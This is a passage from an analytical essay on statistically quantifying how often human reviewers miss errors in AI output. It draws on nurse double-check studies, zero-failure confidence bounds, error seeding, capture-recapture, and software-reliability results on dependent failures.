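|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy dispensing | 95% | 0.5% | 20 |
| Planted in pharmacy orders and carts | 95% | 0.5% | 20 |
| Wrong patient, checklist with a prompt to verify identity | 80% | 2% | 5 |
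| Drug errors in anaesthesia | 58% | 4.2% | 2.4 |
| Wrong patient, checklist without the prompt | 15% | 8.5% | 1.2 |

ISMP's calculation uses the top of this range. The two wrong-patient results come from a simulation in which ten Canadian nurses checked chemotherapy pumps that someone else had set up. The nurses found 51% of all errors with the old checklist and 59% with the new one, so even with the new checklist, the second nurse's check reduced risk by a factor of only 2.4.

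### Why nurses rarely check independently

In the studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses made the required double check for 52% to 97% of doses. These rates mostly measure whether a second nurse took part, not what she did. At one British children's hospital, nurses followed 11 of the 15 steps in the procedure at least 90% of the time but double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time.

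Dose calculation is the step where independence is easiest to achieve. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that a second nurse can calculate a dose before she sees the first nurse's answer. But to compare a label with a prescription, she has to read both, and once she has read one, she expects the other to match. They therefore conclude that a comparison can never be fully independent.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, ten on what affects whether nurses do the check and four on ways to improve adherence. The obstacles include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and having no colleague free. Nurses also skip checks they consider unnecessary, for instance when they trust their own and their colleagues' accuracy. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record the check all improved adherence, but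 the evaluations were limited. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a record of a completed check doesn't show that it was independent.

In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024) saw some of these obstacles during 230 hours of observation on three English children's wards. The rooms for preparing medicines were too small for the number of people who needed them, and interruptions were constant. The formal checks didn't fit the way staff worked. Where two nurses simply sign for a double check, an auditor can't tell from the signatures whether the check was primed or independent.

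### The check as designed and the check as practised

In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, a reply to Koyama and colleagues, ISMP disputes that the evidence counts against double-checking. It objects that most of the studies did not separate independent checks from primed ones, and that six of the 13 measured only adherence. It also objects that more than half covered all medicines, whereas ISMP recommends the check only for a few of the most dangerous ones, so that staff have time to do it properly.

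ISMP is right that we can learn little about good checks from poor ones, and the Sydney study doesn't change that. But ISMP overstates the evidence when it says that all seven studies of effectiveness found fewer errors with a double check. In one study of rural hospitals, 9 of the 10 errors reached the patient when two nurses checked, compared with 16 of 23 when one did. Another study counted four errors under one policy and five under the other, and the two systematic reviews disagree about which policy had four.

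The larger problem is that ISMP and its critics are discussing different quantities. One is the miss rate when people carry out the check as designed. The other is the miss rate of the checks that people actually make, which is an average over all of them:

miss rate in practice = (share independent × miss rate if independent) + (share primed × miss rate if primed) + share with no check

The last term has no miss rate because a check that nobody makes misses every error. Suppose an independent check misses 5% of errors, as ISMP hopes, and a primed one misses 70%, which is about what the geriatric trial implies for a second nurse. Of Sydney's mandatory checks, 1% were independent, 92.5% were primed and 6.5% were incomplete or absent, which gives a miss rate of 71% and a risk reduction factor of 1.4. If half the checks were independent and the rest primed, the factor would be 2.7. To lower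 the miss rate to the 10% that engineers usually allow for an operator's response to an alarm, 92% of the checks would have to be independent, with the rest primed.

Even a check that follows the procedure perfectly is only partly independent. ISMP distinguishes errors that start in one person's head, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors with an outside cause, such as a confusing label. A second nurse will rarely make the same slip, but the same label may mislead her too. If a fifth of errors have an outside cause and she misses 70% of those and 5% of the rest, she misses 18% overall. Her check then reduces errors by a factor of 5.6, compared with 20 if she missed only 5% of all errors.

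A safety argument is about the risk that remains once the system is in use, so it has to use the miss rate in practice. The miss rate for the check as designed can serve as the best case, or as the estimate if someone has shown that people carry out the check that way. Neither a written policy nor signatures show this, since the Sydney hospital had a detailed policy and near-universal compliance with the requirement for a second nurse. ISMP's advice to check fewer medicines more carefully may well be sound, but the extra risk reduction is a forecast until a hospital measures it.

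### From nurses to reviewers of AI output

A developer who writes that "a qualified person independently reviews every output" is describing how the check is meant to work. Approval logs are the equivalent of the second signature. Reviewers have the same reasons to take shortcuts as nurses do, including too little time and a colleague, or an AI, who is usually right. How well they catch errors also depends on the kind of error. Comparing the doses in an AI's treatment plan with the original prescription is like spotting the wrong vial, but judging whether the plan suits the patient is a plausibility review, and the nurses did much worse at those.

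The hospital miss rates themselves don't apply to human review of AI output. Two nurses on a ward work amid the same noise, which doesn't affect an AI. A junior nurse may hesitate to correct a senior one. The first nurse may also relax because a second will check. An AI won't, but its developer might release a less reliable model because people will review its output.

The better results for optional checks probably don't carry over to human review of AI output either, because a nurse could ask for help when she felt unsure, and an AI may give a wrong answer without any sign of uncertainty.

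How people review an AI's work should be easier to study than how nurses check medicines. The Sydney researchers needed trained observers beside the nurses for months. Review software could record whether a reviewer opened the source documents and whether she wrote down her own answer before seeing the AI's. These records would show how many reviews were primed, but measuring how many mistakes reviewers miss would require planting errors in the AI's work.

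## How many AI errors must reviewers face before a low miss rate is shown?

A reviewer can miss an error only when there is one, so the sample size for her miss rate is the number of AI errors she has reviewed. If the AI errs in one report in 1,000, a log of 10,000 approved reports covers only about ten chances to miss an error. A reviewer who misses a quarter of the AI's errors would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

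Suppose her true miss rate is m and she faces n errors, each a separate trial with the same chance of a miss. She catches them all with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. By the usual convention, we rule out any m that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − m)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives the highest value that we can't rule out, with 95% confidence:

upper bound on the miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

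For n above 30 or so, this is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without one, a surgeon can say only that the risk is probably below 1%.

A miss doesn't make the claim impossible, but the reviewer then has to face more errors:

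| Claim, at 95% confidence | Errors needed if she misses none | If she misses one | If she misses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The team has to choose a column before it starts. If it plans for 299 errors but continues to 473 whenever the reviewer misses exactly one, a reviewer whose true miss rate is 1% has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

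These numbers are minimums, and they are likely to be enough only for a reviewer whose true miss rate is far below the claimed one. A reviewer who misses 9% of errors would catch 29 in a row only 6% of the time, and one who misses 2% would do so 56% of the time.

The bound assumes that the n errors are representative of those she will face later. Williams doubts that such statistics apply to AI-drafted legal documents at all, because a judgement about one particular document doesn't generalise to others. That is a good reason not to declare a single brief safe based on the reviewer's record. But a safety argument is about a stream of briefs, which a team can sample as long as the work doesn't change too much.

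If a team also has to estimate the AI's error rate, multiplying the upper bound on that rate by the upper bound on the reviewers' miss rate gives a stricter result than 95% confidence requires, because combining the bounds compounds their pessimism, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. The team could instead state its earlier knowledge openly as a Bayesian prior, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) recommend in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*.

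### What happens as the AI improves?

Dividing the number of errors by the AI's error rate gives the number of outputs that a team has to review, on average, to meet that many errors:

| AI error rate | Outputs to show a miss rate below 10% | Outputs to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,450 | 14,950 |
| 0.1% | 29,000 | 299,000 |
| 0.01% | 290,000 | 2,990,000 |

This assumes she misses nothing. Somebody also has to establish which outputs were wrong, including among those she approved. A developer may well replace the model before the count is complete.

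Counting the harmful outputs that get past review also requires a large sample. If the AI makes errors in 0.1% of outputs and reviewers miss 1% of those errors, one faulty output in 100,000 gets through. Showing a rate that low takes about 299,600 outputs with no escapes. If the company's target is a fixed rate of harm, the required number of outputs stays the same as the AI improves, because a better AI allows a higher miss rate, but the credit claimed for the review becomes harder to support.

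Software engineers met the same difficulty decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Observing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Engineers hoped to avoid such long tests by running several versions of the software and multiplying their failure rates, but this is valid only if the versions fail independently.

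Butler and Finelli show why a feasible test can't establish that independence. Suppose three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and that two or more fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

The same thing can happen with human review. Suppose an AI errs once in 1,000 outputs, and its reviewer misses 1% of reference errors but 10% of the AI's errors. In a trial of 1,000 outputs, there is a 90% chance that no errors will escape, so the trial can't distinguish the true escape rate of one in 10,000 from the one in 100,000 expected if human and AI failures were independent.

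Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for some period without failure, the observer should still expect an even chance of a failure within another period of the same length. They add that measuring the dependence between program versions directly from operation is limited by the same shortage of data.

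They also describe diminishing returns from testing. In data from one command-and-control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, because the most frequent faults appeared and were fixed first. Similarly, a developer who fixes an AI's most common errors leaves the rare ones, which reviewers may not encounter for a long time.

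Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that faster computers have since made much longer tests feasible, so other doubts, such as whether the test judges the answers correctly, matter more. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit on what a team can show, which depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers help less with human review, because people have to read all 299,000 reports even if an AI can produce them quickly.

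But the failure rates claimed for reviewers are usually far higher than one in a billion. Many developers could collect 29 errors, and some could collect 299.

### Twenty reviewers and four errors

Many people's reviews of the same few errors can't simply be added up to reach these numbers, because they are not separate trials. Suppose 20 reviewers each check the same four faulty drafts, as Biro's physicians did, but this time nobody misses anything. If these 80 reviews were separate trials, the formula would give an upper bound of 3.7%. But if a draft contains an obvious error, all 20 people will probably catch it, and a careful reviewer will probably catch all four.

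Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an estimate. When everyone reviews the same errors, it is

design effect = 1 + (reviewers − 1) × ρₑ + (errors − 1) × ρᵣ

Here ρₑ is the correlation between two people's results on the same error, and ρᵣ is the correlation between one person's results on two errors. If ρₑ is 0.3 and ρᵣ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1, or 7. Dividing 80 by 7 gives an effective sample of about 11, and the upper bound rises to 23%.

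The same 80 reviews can be worth much more or much less:

| Who reviews what | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper bound if nobody misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, four different errors each | 1.3 | 62 | 4.8% |
| 20 people, the same four errors | 7.0 | 11 | 23% |
| One person, 80 errors | 8.9 | 9 | 28% |
| 80 people, the same error | 24.7 | 3 | 60% |

Recruiting more people to review the same four errors hardly helps. With ρₑ at 0.3, four errors provide at most as much information as 13 independent trials (4 / 0.3), however many people review them. If reviewers either all missed or all caught each error, the four errors would provide only as much information as four trials, giving an upper bound of 53% on the miss rate.

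The correlations here are invented, and using an effective sample size in the zero-miss formula gives only a rough approximation. A record with no misses can't provide better values, because there is nothing to correlate. The physicians in Biro's study missed all four errors about equally often, which suggests a small ρₑ, but four errors are too few to estimate it. In the experiment with teaching videos, reviewers missed small planted errors much more often than large ones, so the choice of error clearly mattered there.

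Which correlation matters also depends on the claim. If one named person will do all the reviewing, 80 different errors can count as 80 trials of her, and ρᵣ can be ignored. It matters again if the company later hires another reviewer. Fifty AI errors that all come from one outdated page in a manual count as closer to one trial than to fifty.

### Seeded errors

A team can get enough errors by planting them in the outputs, which is called seeding. If 5% of outputs contain a seeded error, reviewers encounter 299 errors in 5,980 outputs, instead of the 299,000 outputs needed without seeding, and the team knows where each seeded error is.

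Seeding errors takes time, because somebody has to write convincing ones and remove them all before anyone acts on the output. Reviewers also need about 50 hours to check 299 seeded outputs at ten minutes each. The more serious problem is that the result may not apply to the AI's own errors.

Seeded errors can easily be too obvious. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too basic to distinguish good reviewers from bad, so Litvak made subtler errors, partly by deleting key passages. Of the final 100 errors, the best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. The systems' apparent miss rates thus depended heavily on how subtle the planted errors were, and Litvak doesn't know how those errors compare with the ones in real papers.

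Suppose reviewers catch all 299 seeds, but a fifth of the AI's errors are of a kind that nobody thought to plant, and the reviewers miss half of those. Their true miss rate is then at least 10%, although the test with seeds suggests it is below 1%. Seeds copied from the AI's own past errors are more realistic, but the team can copy only errors that somebody noticed.

### Rare errors and alert reviewers

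Seeding also makes errors more common, which can change how people review. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses in the original experiment rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change detectably. The shift was larger when people were told after every trial whether they were right. Reviewers at work rarely learn this, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, a possible sign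 of publication bias. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

A field experiment shows that test items can change how people perform on the real work. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 people on a crowdsourcing platform look for cancerous blood cells in images. A third of the images were test items with known answers, and people received feedback on those. Of the other images, 20% always showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the test items were also cancerous, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. When half the test items were cancerous, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

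Adding more reviewers may not fix this. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which students knew that only 10% of cells were cancerous. The students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes among seven students missed even more, because the rarity of cancerous cells biased all the students in the same direction.

A reviewer may also have good reason to check less when errors are rare. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models someone who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of an escaped error. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, but costs ten hours if it escapes. The reviewer who minimises total time lets errors through in 0.85% of outputs however good the AI is, until the AI errs less often than that and checking stops being worthwhile. The miss rate therefore rises as the AI improves:

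| AI error rate | Outputs that go out with an error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 0.85% | 10% |
| 1.7% | 0.85% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% |

If seeded errors raised the error rate that this reviewer expects from 1.7% to 8.5%, the team would measure a miss rate of 10%, but her miss rate would rise to 50% once the seeding stopped and she adjusted. Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked figures in company briefs. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment used a single AI model, so its results only suggest how people might behave.

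Seeding reduces the number of outputs needed because it makes errors more common. Planting errors in 5% of outputs makes errors about 50 times as frequent as they would be with an AI's 0.1% error rate alone. If the team planted only one seed for every real error, it would again need 299,000 outputs. The team could instead keep seeding permanently, so that reviewers always work under the conditions in which they were tested.

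Airports do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system many countries require. It adds fake weapons and explosives to X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training. The paper cites research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it. However, performance data are classified, so outsiders can't use them to estimate a miss rate.

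### Learning what the seeds look like

Becker and colleagues' experiments suggest that people learn to look for the kinds of target that testers plant. Students searched 250 displays of L-shaped figures for a T, which appeared in 10% of them. Mixing in 50 extra displays that all contained a T improved detection in the original 250. In a second experiment, the target could be a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same target letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other.

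In a later version, 80% of the extra displays contained one letter and 20% the other:

| Letter | Found without extra displays | Found with them |
|---|---|---|
| In 80% of extra displays | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| In 20% of extra displays | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The second increase was not statistically significant. The benefit was similar for students who received no feedback on the extra displays and so could not tell them from the rest. The students were apparently responding to how often each letter appeared. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that participants looked first at shapes resembling the more common target.

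If this carries over to written reports, a team that mostly plants wrong doses will make its reviewers better at finding wrong doses, and the measured miss rate will be too low for other kinds of error. The team would therefore need to plant many kinds of error, in roughly the same proportions as the AI makes them. But letters on a screen are very different from reports, and a reviewer who understands an argument may generalise better from one kind of error to another.

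A reviewer might also recognise seeds as fakes, for example because they are all in the same section or don't match the AI's style. She could then pass every test while missing most real errors. Becker and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because their planted targets were identical to the real ones.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Seeds measure how well reviewers catch errors that the team invented. To find out how many of the AI's own errors they miss, the team needs to know how many there were, and it usually knows only about those that somebody noticed. Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates the total from the overlap between two reviewers who check the same outputs separately:

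estimated total = (errors the first finds × errors the second finds) / errors both find

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If the first reviewer also found 80% of all the errors, there are 50 in total. Together they found 46, so four would remain undetected.

That step assumes that the errors the second reviewer found were no easier for the first than the rest. The earlier example with easy and hard cases shows what happens when they were easier. Two reviewers with the same abilities miss 5% of errors on easy cases and 60% on hard ones, and neither influences the other:

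| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI errors** | 900 | 2,000 | 2,900 |
| **Each reviewer finds** | 855 | 800 | 1,655 |
| **Both find** | 812 | 320 | 1,132 |
| **Neither finds** | 2 | 720 | 722 |

The formula estimates a total of about 2,419 errors. The reviewers have found 2,178, so the team would think 241 remain, a third of the true 722. The team would also estimate each reviewer's miss rate at 32%, when it is actually 43%. Because both reviewers find the same easy errors, their lists overlap more than they would under independence, which makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are.

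Applying the formula separately to easy and hard cases would give the right totals here, but real errors don't fall into two distinct groups. The overlap grows further if the second reviewer reads the first one's comments. If the reviewers have different strengths, the overlap shrinks and the formula overestimates the number of remaining errors.

Errors that nobody can find have no effect on the overlap. If the AI made another 500 of them, the estimate would still be 2,419. Litvak considers a related method, which divides the number of errors found by the catch rate on planted errors. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of one kind, the team assumes that there are ten times as many real errors of that kind as reviewers found. Litvak points out that this fails for kinds of error that no system catches.

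Capture-recapture also assumes that everything the reviewers flag is a real error. Latent-class models drop that assumption. They treat whether each output is faulty as unknown, and estimate the share of faulty outputs along with each reviewer's miss rate and false alarm rate. The simplest version assumes that the reviewers' verdicts are independent of one another among faulty outputs and among correct ones.

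With two reviewers, there are five unknowns: the share of outputs that contain errors, two miss rates and two false alarm rates. The team can't solve for all five because the two-by-two table of verdicts gives only three independent numbers. With three reviewers, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, which is enough to estimate everything but leaves nothing to check the independence assumption.

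When that assumption is false, the answer can be worse than with capture-recapture. Suppose three reviewers with the same abilities check the 100,000 outputs in the example and never flag a correct one. The model fits their verdicts perfectly with these values:

| | True value | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 2,900 | 1,791 |
| Miss rate | 43% | 21% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 0.24% |

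Because only some reviewers flag a typical hard error, the model classifies many hard errors as correct outputs that someone flagged by mistake. Having an expert verify each flag would prevent this, and it takes much less work than checking all 100,000 outputs.

Adding a fourth reviewer would reveal the poor fit, because all four would flag 784 outputs, while the model predicts about 715. The team could then add a separate hidden group for hard errors. But if all four reviewers always miss an error, no model can distinguish it from a correct output using only their verdicts.

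## What can be claimed when the dependence is unknown?

A team that has too few AI errors to measure how often reviewers miss them may still know how often the AI and the person each fail. Those two rates limit how often both can fail. If the AI misses a share p of hazards and the person misses a share q, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p, q)

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. The upper one holds because the hazards that both miss can't outnumber those that either one misses. The lower one is zero unless p and q add up to more than 100%, in which case the two must miss some of the same hazards.

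Suppose the AI misses 1% of hazards and the person misses 10%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.1% of hazards, and the person's check would reduce risk by a factor of 10. But both could miss as many as 1%, because the hazards the AI misses may all be among those the person misses. In that case the check would add nothing, so the two rates alone support no credit for it. A reviewer who misses only 2% doesn't change this, because that 2% could still include every hazard the AI misses.

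Miss rates alone justify crediting human review with some risk reduction only if the person misses fewer hazards than the AI. The reduction factor is then at least p/q, where p is the AI's miss rate and q is the person's. In Radpour's laboratory, the AI missed 30% of hazards and the person missed 20%, so the factor is at least 1.5.

### What extra knowledge buys

One option is to put a cap on the correlation between the two parties' failures. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, combine the Fréchet bounds with this formula:

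P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which is 0 under independence. If the formula gives more than the Fréchet upper bound, the bound applies instead. For the AI that misses 1% and the person who misses 10%:

| Cap on the correlation | Both miss, at most | Share of the AI's misses | Risk reduction factor, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 10% | 10 |
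| 0.01 | 0.13% | 13% | 7.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 25% | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.40% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.70% | 70% | 1.4 |
| 0.3 or more | 1% | 100% | 1 |

A seemingly weak correlation can remove most of the credit. Complete overlap here corresponds to a correlation of only 0.30, because unequal failure rates limit the correlation just as they limit kappa. A cap taken from another task may therefore be useless. For example, Shi and colleagues' unaided raters and Sonnet had a correlation of about 0.39, which is above the maximum possible here. The cap also needs a justification, and the obvious way to provide one is to count joint failures, which would make the cap unnecessary.

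A team can also split the hazards into kinds and apply the Fréchet bound to each. Suppose it knows which hazards give the AI trouble, and that people find those easy:

| Kind of hazard | Number | AI misses | Person misses | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for the AI | 1,000 | 82 | 10 | 10 |
| All others | 9,000 | 18 | 990 | 18 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 28 |

The overall rates are still 1% and 10%, but the person's check must reduce risk by a factor of at least 3.6, whatever the dependence within each kind of hazard. This minimum reduction is guaranteed only because the person outperforms the AI on one kind. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, the AI's error rate was below the reviewer's miss rate on both, so the split alone would not justify crediting her with any risk reduction.

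She can earn some if the team is willing to assume that the AI's answer doesn't influence her, so that the two fail independently on each single case. The remaining problem is that some cases are harder than others, and Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, show how much harm that can do. They consider two programs from the same development process, and let k be the failure probability on the hardest input divided by that on the easiest. Unless failures are very common, the joint failure probability is at most

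(k + 1)² / 4k

times what independence predicts. In an archive of about 3,000 programs for one simple problem, k was 2.25, so joint failures could be at most 17% more frequent than under independence. With a k of 100, they could be 25 times as frequent.

For an AI and a reviewer, the two ratios, j and k, will usually differ, and the same reasoning gives a limit of ((1 + √(jk)) / (√j + √k))². In the easy-and-hard example, the AI's error rate varied by a factor of 20 and the reviewer's miss rate by a factor of 12, so the limit is 4.3, compared with a true value of 4.1. A team that knew only the two averages and how widely each rate varied could have claimed a factor of 2.2, close to the true 2.3. But Bishop and Strigini caution that nobody yet has a credible way to estimate such difficulty values for a particular safety application.

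A team that measures the conditional miss probability doesn't need any of these assumptions. If a reviewer misses two out of 61 representative AI errors, the team can be 95% confident, based on the counts in the previous section, that she misses fewer than 10% of such errors. It can then claim that her review reduces risk by a factor of 10, even if the AI's explanations influence her. If the AI misses 1% of hazards, the team must test it on about 6,100 hazards to find 61 misses.

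### Many checkers

Adding more checkers doesn't remove the problem. Suppose three checkers vote on each output and each is wrong 10% of the time. *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (2021) shows that the majority can be wrong up to 15% of the time, which is worse than relying on one checker. This happens when exactly two of the three are wrong whenever any are. As more checkers are added, the worst case approaches 20%.

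Knowing how strongly any two checkers' errors correlate narrows this a lot. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, an online post about AI systems that debate each other, applies a standard inequality to a large group of checkers. If each has error rate e and any two have correlation ρ, then

P(majority wrong) ≤ v / (v + (½ − e)²), where v = ρe(1 − e)

With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.1, the majority could be wrong 5.3% of the time. That happens if half the checkers err on 5.3% of outputs, just enough to spoil the vote, while on the rest each errs 7.8% of the time. This pattern reproduces both measurements, so nobody could rule it out from them. (The formula is exact for correlations up to 0.44 at this error rate and too pessimistic above that.)

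*When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) gives a more familiar rule that many checkers with correlation ρ behave like 1/ρ independent ones, which here would be about ten. But a vote among nine or eleven independent checkers would be wrong on fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs, while the worst case for the correlated checkers is about 1 in 19. The rule is a reasonable guide to how much the group's average varies, but it doesn't guarantee that the vote will rarely fail.

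For human review, it is more common that any one checker can stop an output. An error then escapes only if all of them miss it, and the same inequality gives a worst case, for any number of checkers, that approaches

ρe / (ρe + 1 − e)

In Han's example, each check missed 30% of errors, the correlation was 0.3, and 1.8% of errors survived ten checks. The formula gives 11.4%. Both results are consistent with the same miss rates for single checks and for pairs. In Han's model, errors range smoothly from easy to hard to catch, whereas in the worst case every check misses the same 11.4% of errors and each check misses 21% of the rest. A team would have to test three or more checks together to tell the two cases apart.

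### A check that may be perfect

There is one situation in which multiplying two probabilities is safe even though some cases are harder than others. Littlewood and Rushby studied it because of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, and might have no design faults at all. They show that

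P(both fail) ≤ P(first system fails) × P(second system is imperfect)

"Perfect" here means that the system will never fail, however long it operates. The two systems can fail together only if the second is imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect second system fails whenever the first does. The multiplication is valid because imperfection is a property of the system as a whole. If the first system fails, the case was probably hard, but that doesn't make the second system any more likely to contain a fault.

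An assessor's beliefs about the two systems can still be linked, for example by a worry that the designers of both misunderstood the same safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for common causes:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(first fails) × P(second is imperfect)

The bound is 2 in 100,000 if C is 1 in 100,000, the first system fails once in 1,000 demands, and the second has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Half of that bound comes from C. They also describe a rule for assessors who can state only their confidence in each figure: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% sure that the first probability is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure that the second is too, can be at least 85% sure that the joint failure probability is below 1 in 100 million.

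A person could be the second system only if she caught every error of the relevant kind, however tired or rushed she was. Even a pharmacist who only compares doses with prescriptions will sometimes misread a number, and she may do so on the same badly printed prescription that misled the AI. Whether she makes a mistake depends on the case, so the argument no longer works.

A narrow check can justify some of the credit even when the dependence is unknown. If the pharmacist's procedure has a 5% chance of being flawed, and she slips at most 2% of the time on even the most confusing prescriptions, she misses at most 7% of the AI's dose errors, so her review can be credited with reducing them by a factor of 14. But the 2% limit must hold for her worst cases, which an average over ordinary prescriptions wouldn't show.

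It would be better to let a simple program compare the doses and have people examine the program before anyone uses it. Their verdict on the program is right or wrong for all future cases, which is the kind of claim Littlewood and Rushby's result requires. The credit then goes to the program, and only for the property it checks.

That property can be the wrong one. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device could detect low fuel, but because of a fault in the requirements, the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Comparing doses has the same weakness when the prescription is wrong.

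### Choosing the worst prior

Few people can honestly supply a full Bayesian prior, which specifies how likely every possible failure rate is. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs, such as "I am 75% sure that the failure rate is below 2%". The analyst then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit these beliefs.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, apply this to dependence itself. Engineers had told them that they multiplied two deliberately pessimistic failure rates and hoped that the pessimism would make up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo instead ask for the assessor's doubt, d, that the two systems' failures are no worse than independent. The worst prior puts all of that doubt on complete overlap:

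P(both fail) ≤ (1 − d) × pq + d × min(p, q)

If the AI misses 1% of errors, the person misses 10%, and there is a 10% doubt that their failures are independent, the bound on joint failure is 0.19%, which is 5.3 times lower than the AI's miss rate alone. Successful operation can tighten the bound. In their example, two systems each fail once in 1,000 demands and the doubt is again 10%, so the bound starts at about 1 in 10,000. After 2,000 demands without a joint failure, it falls to about 1 in 50,000.

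The same approach works for tests of a reviewer. Suppose an assessor is 75% sure that the reviewer misses at most 2% of the AI's errors, and wants to claim that the reviewer misses at most 10%. The worst prior puts 75% of the probability on a miss rate of exactly 2% and the other 25% just above 10%. If the reviewer then catches 22 errors in a row, the assessor can be 95% sure of the claim. If the assessor were only 50% sure at the start, the reviewer would have to catch 35 in a row.

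#### When a clean record lowers confidence

These calculations treat each test as a separate trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, ask what happens if the assessor isn't sure of that. They add a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another, and let the assessor state how likely it is that failures cluster. Applying their method to the reviewer, with a 5% doubt of this kind, gives the right-hand column:

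| AI errors caught in a row | Confidence in the claim, no doubt about the tests | Confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 88% | 84% |
| 28 | 97% | 88% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 69% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 4% |

Confidence rises at first, peaks at 88% and then falls towards zero, even though the reviewer never misses an error. The worst prior assigns the 5% to the possibility that her true miss rate is just above 10% and that she either passes every test or fails every test. She would then have a 90% chance of a perfect record, however long it was. A reviewer who really missed 2% of errors would catch 300 in a row only about once in 400 attempts, so a longer clean record increasingly favours the pessimistic explanation.

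Salako and Zhao suggest ordinary reasons why this might happen, such as tests that are too easy or a scoring method that overlooks failures. Both could easily occur with planted errors. Even a very small doubt can matter. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023), a system passes 100,000 tests, but a doubt of 0.35% raises the failure rate that the assessor can rule out with 99% confidence from about 5 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

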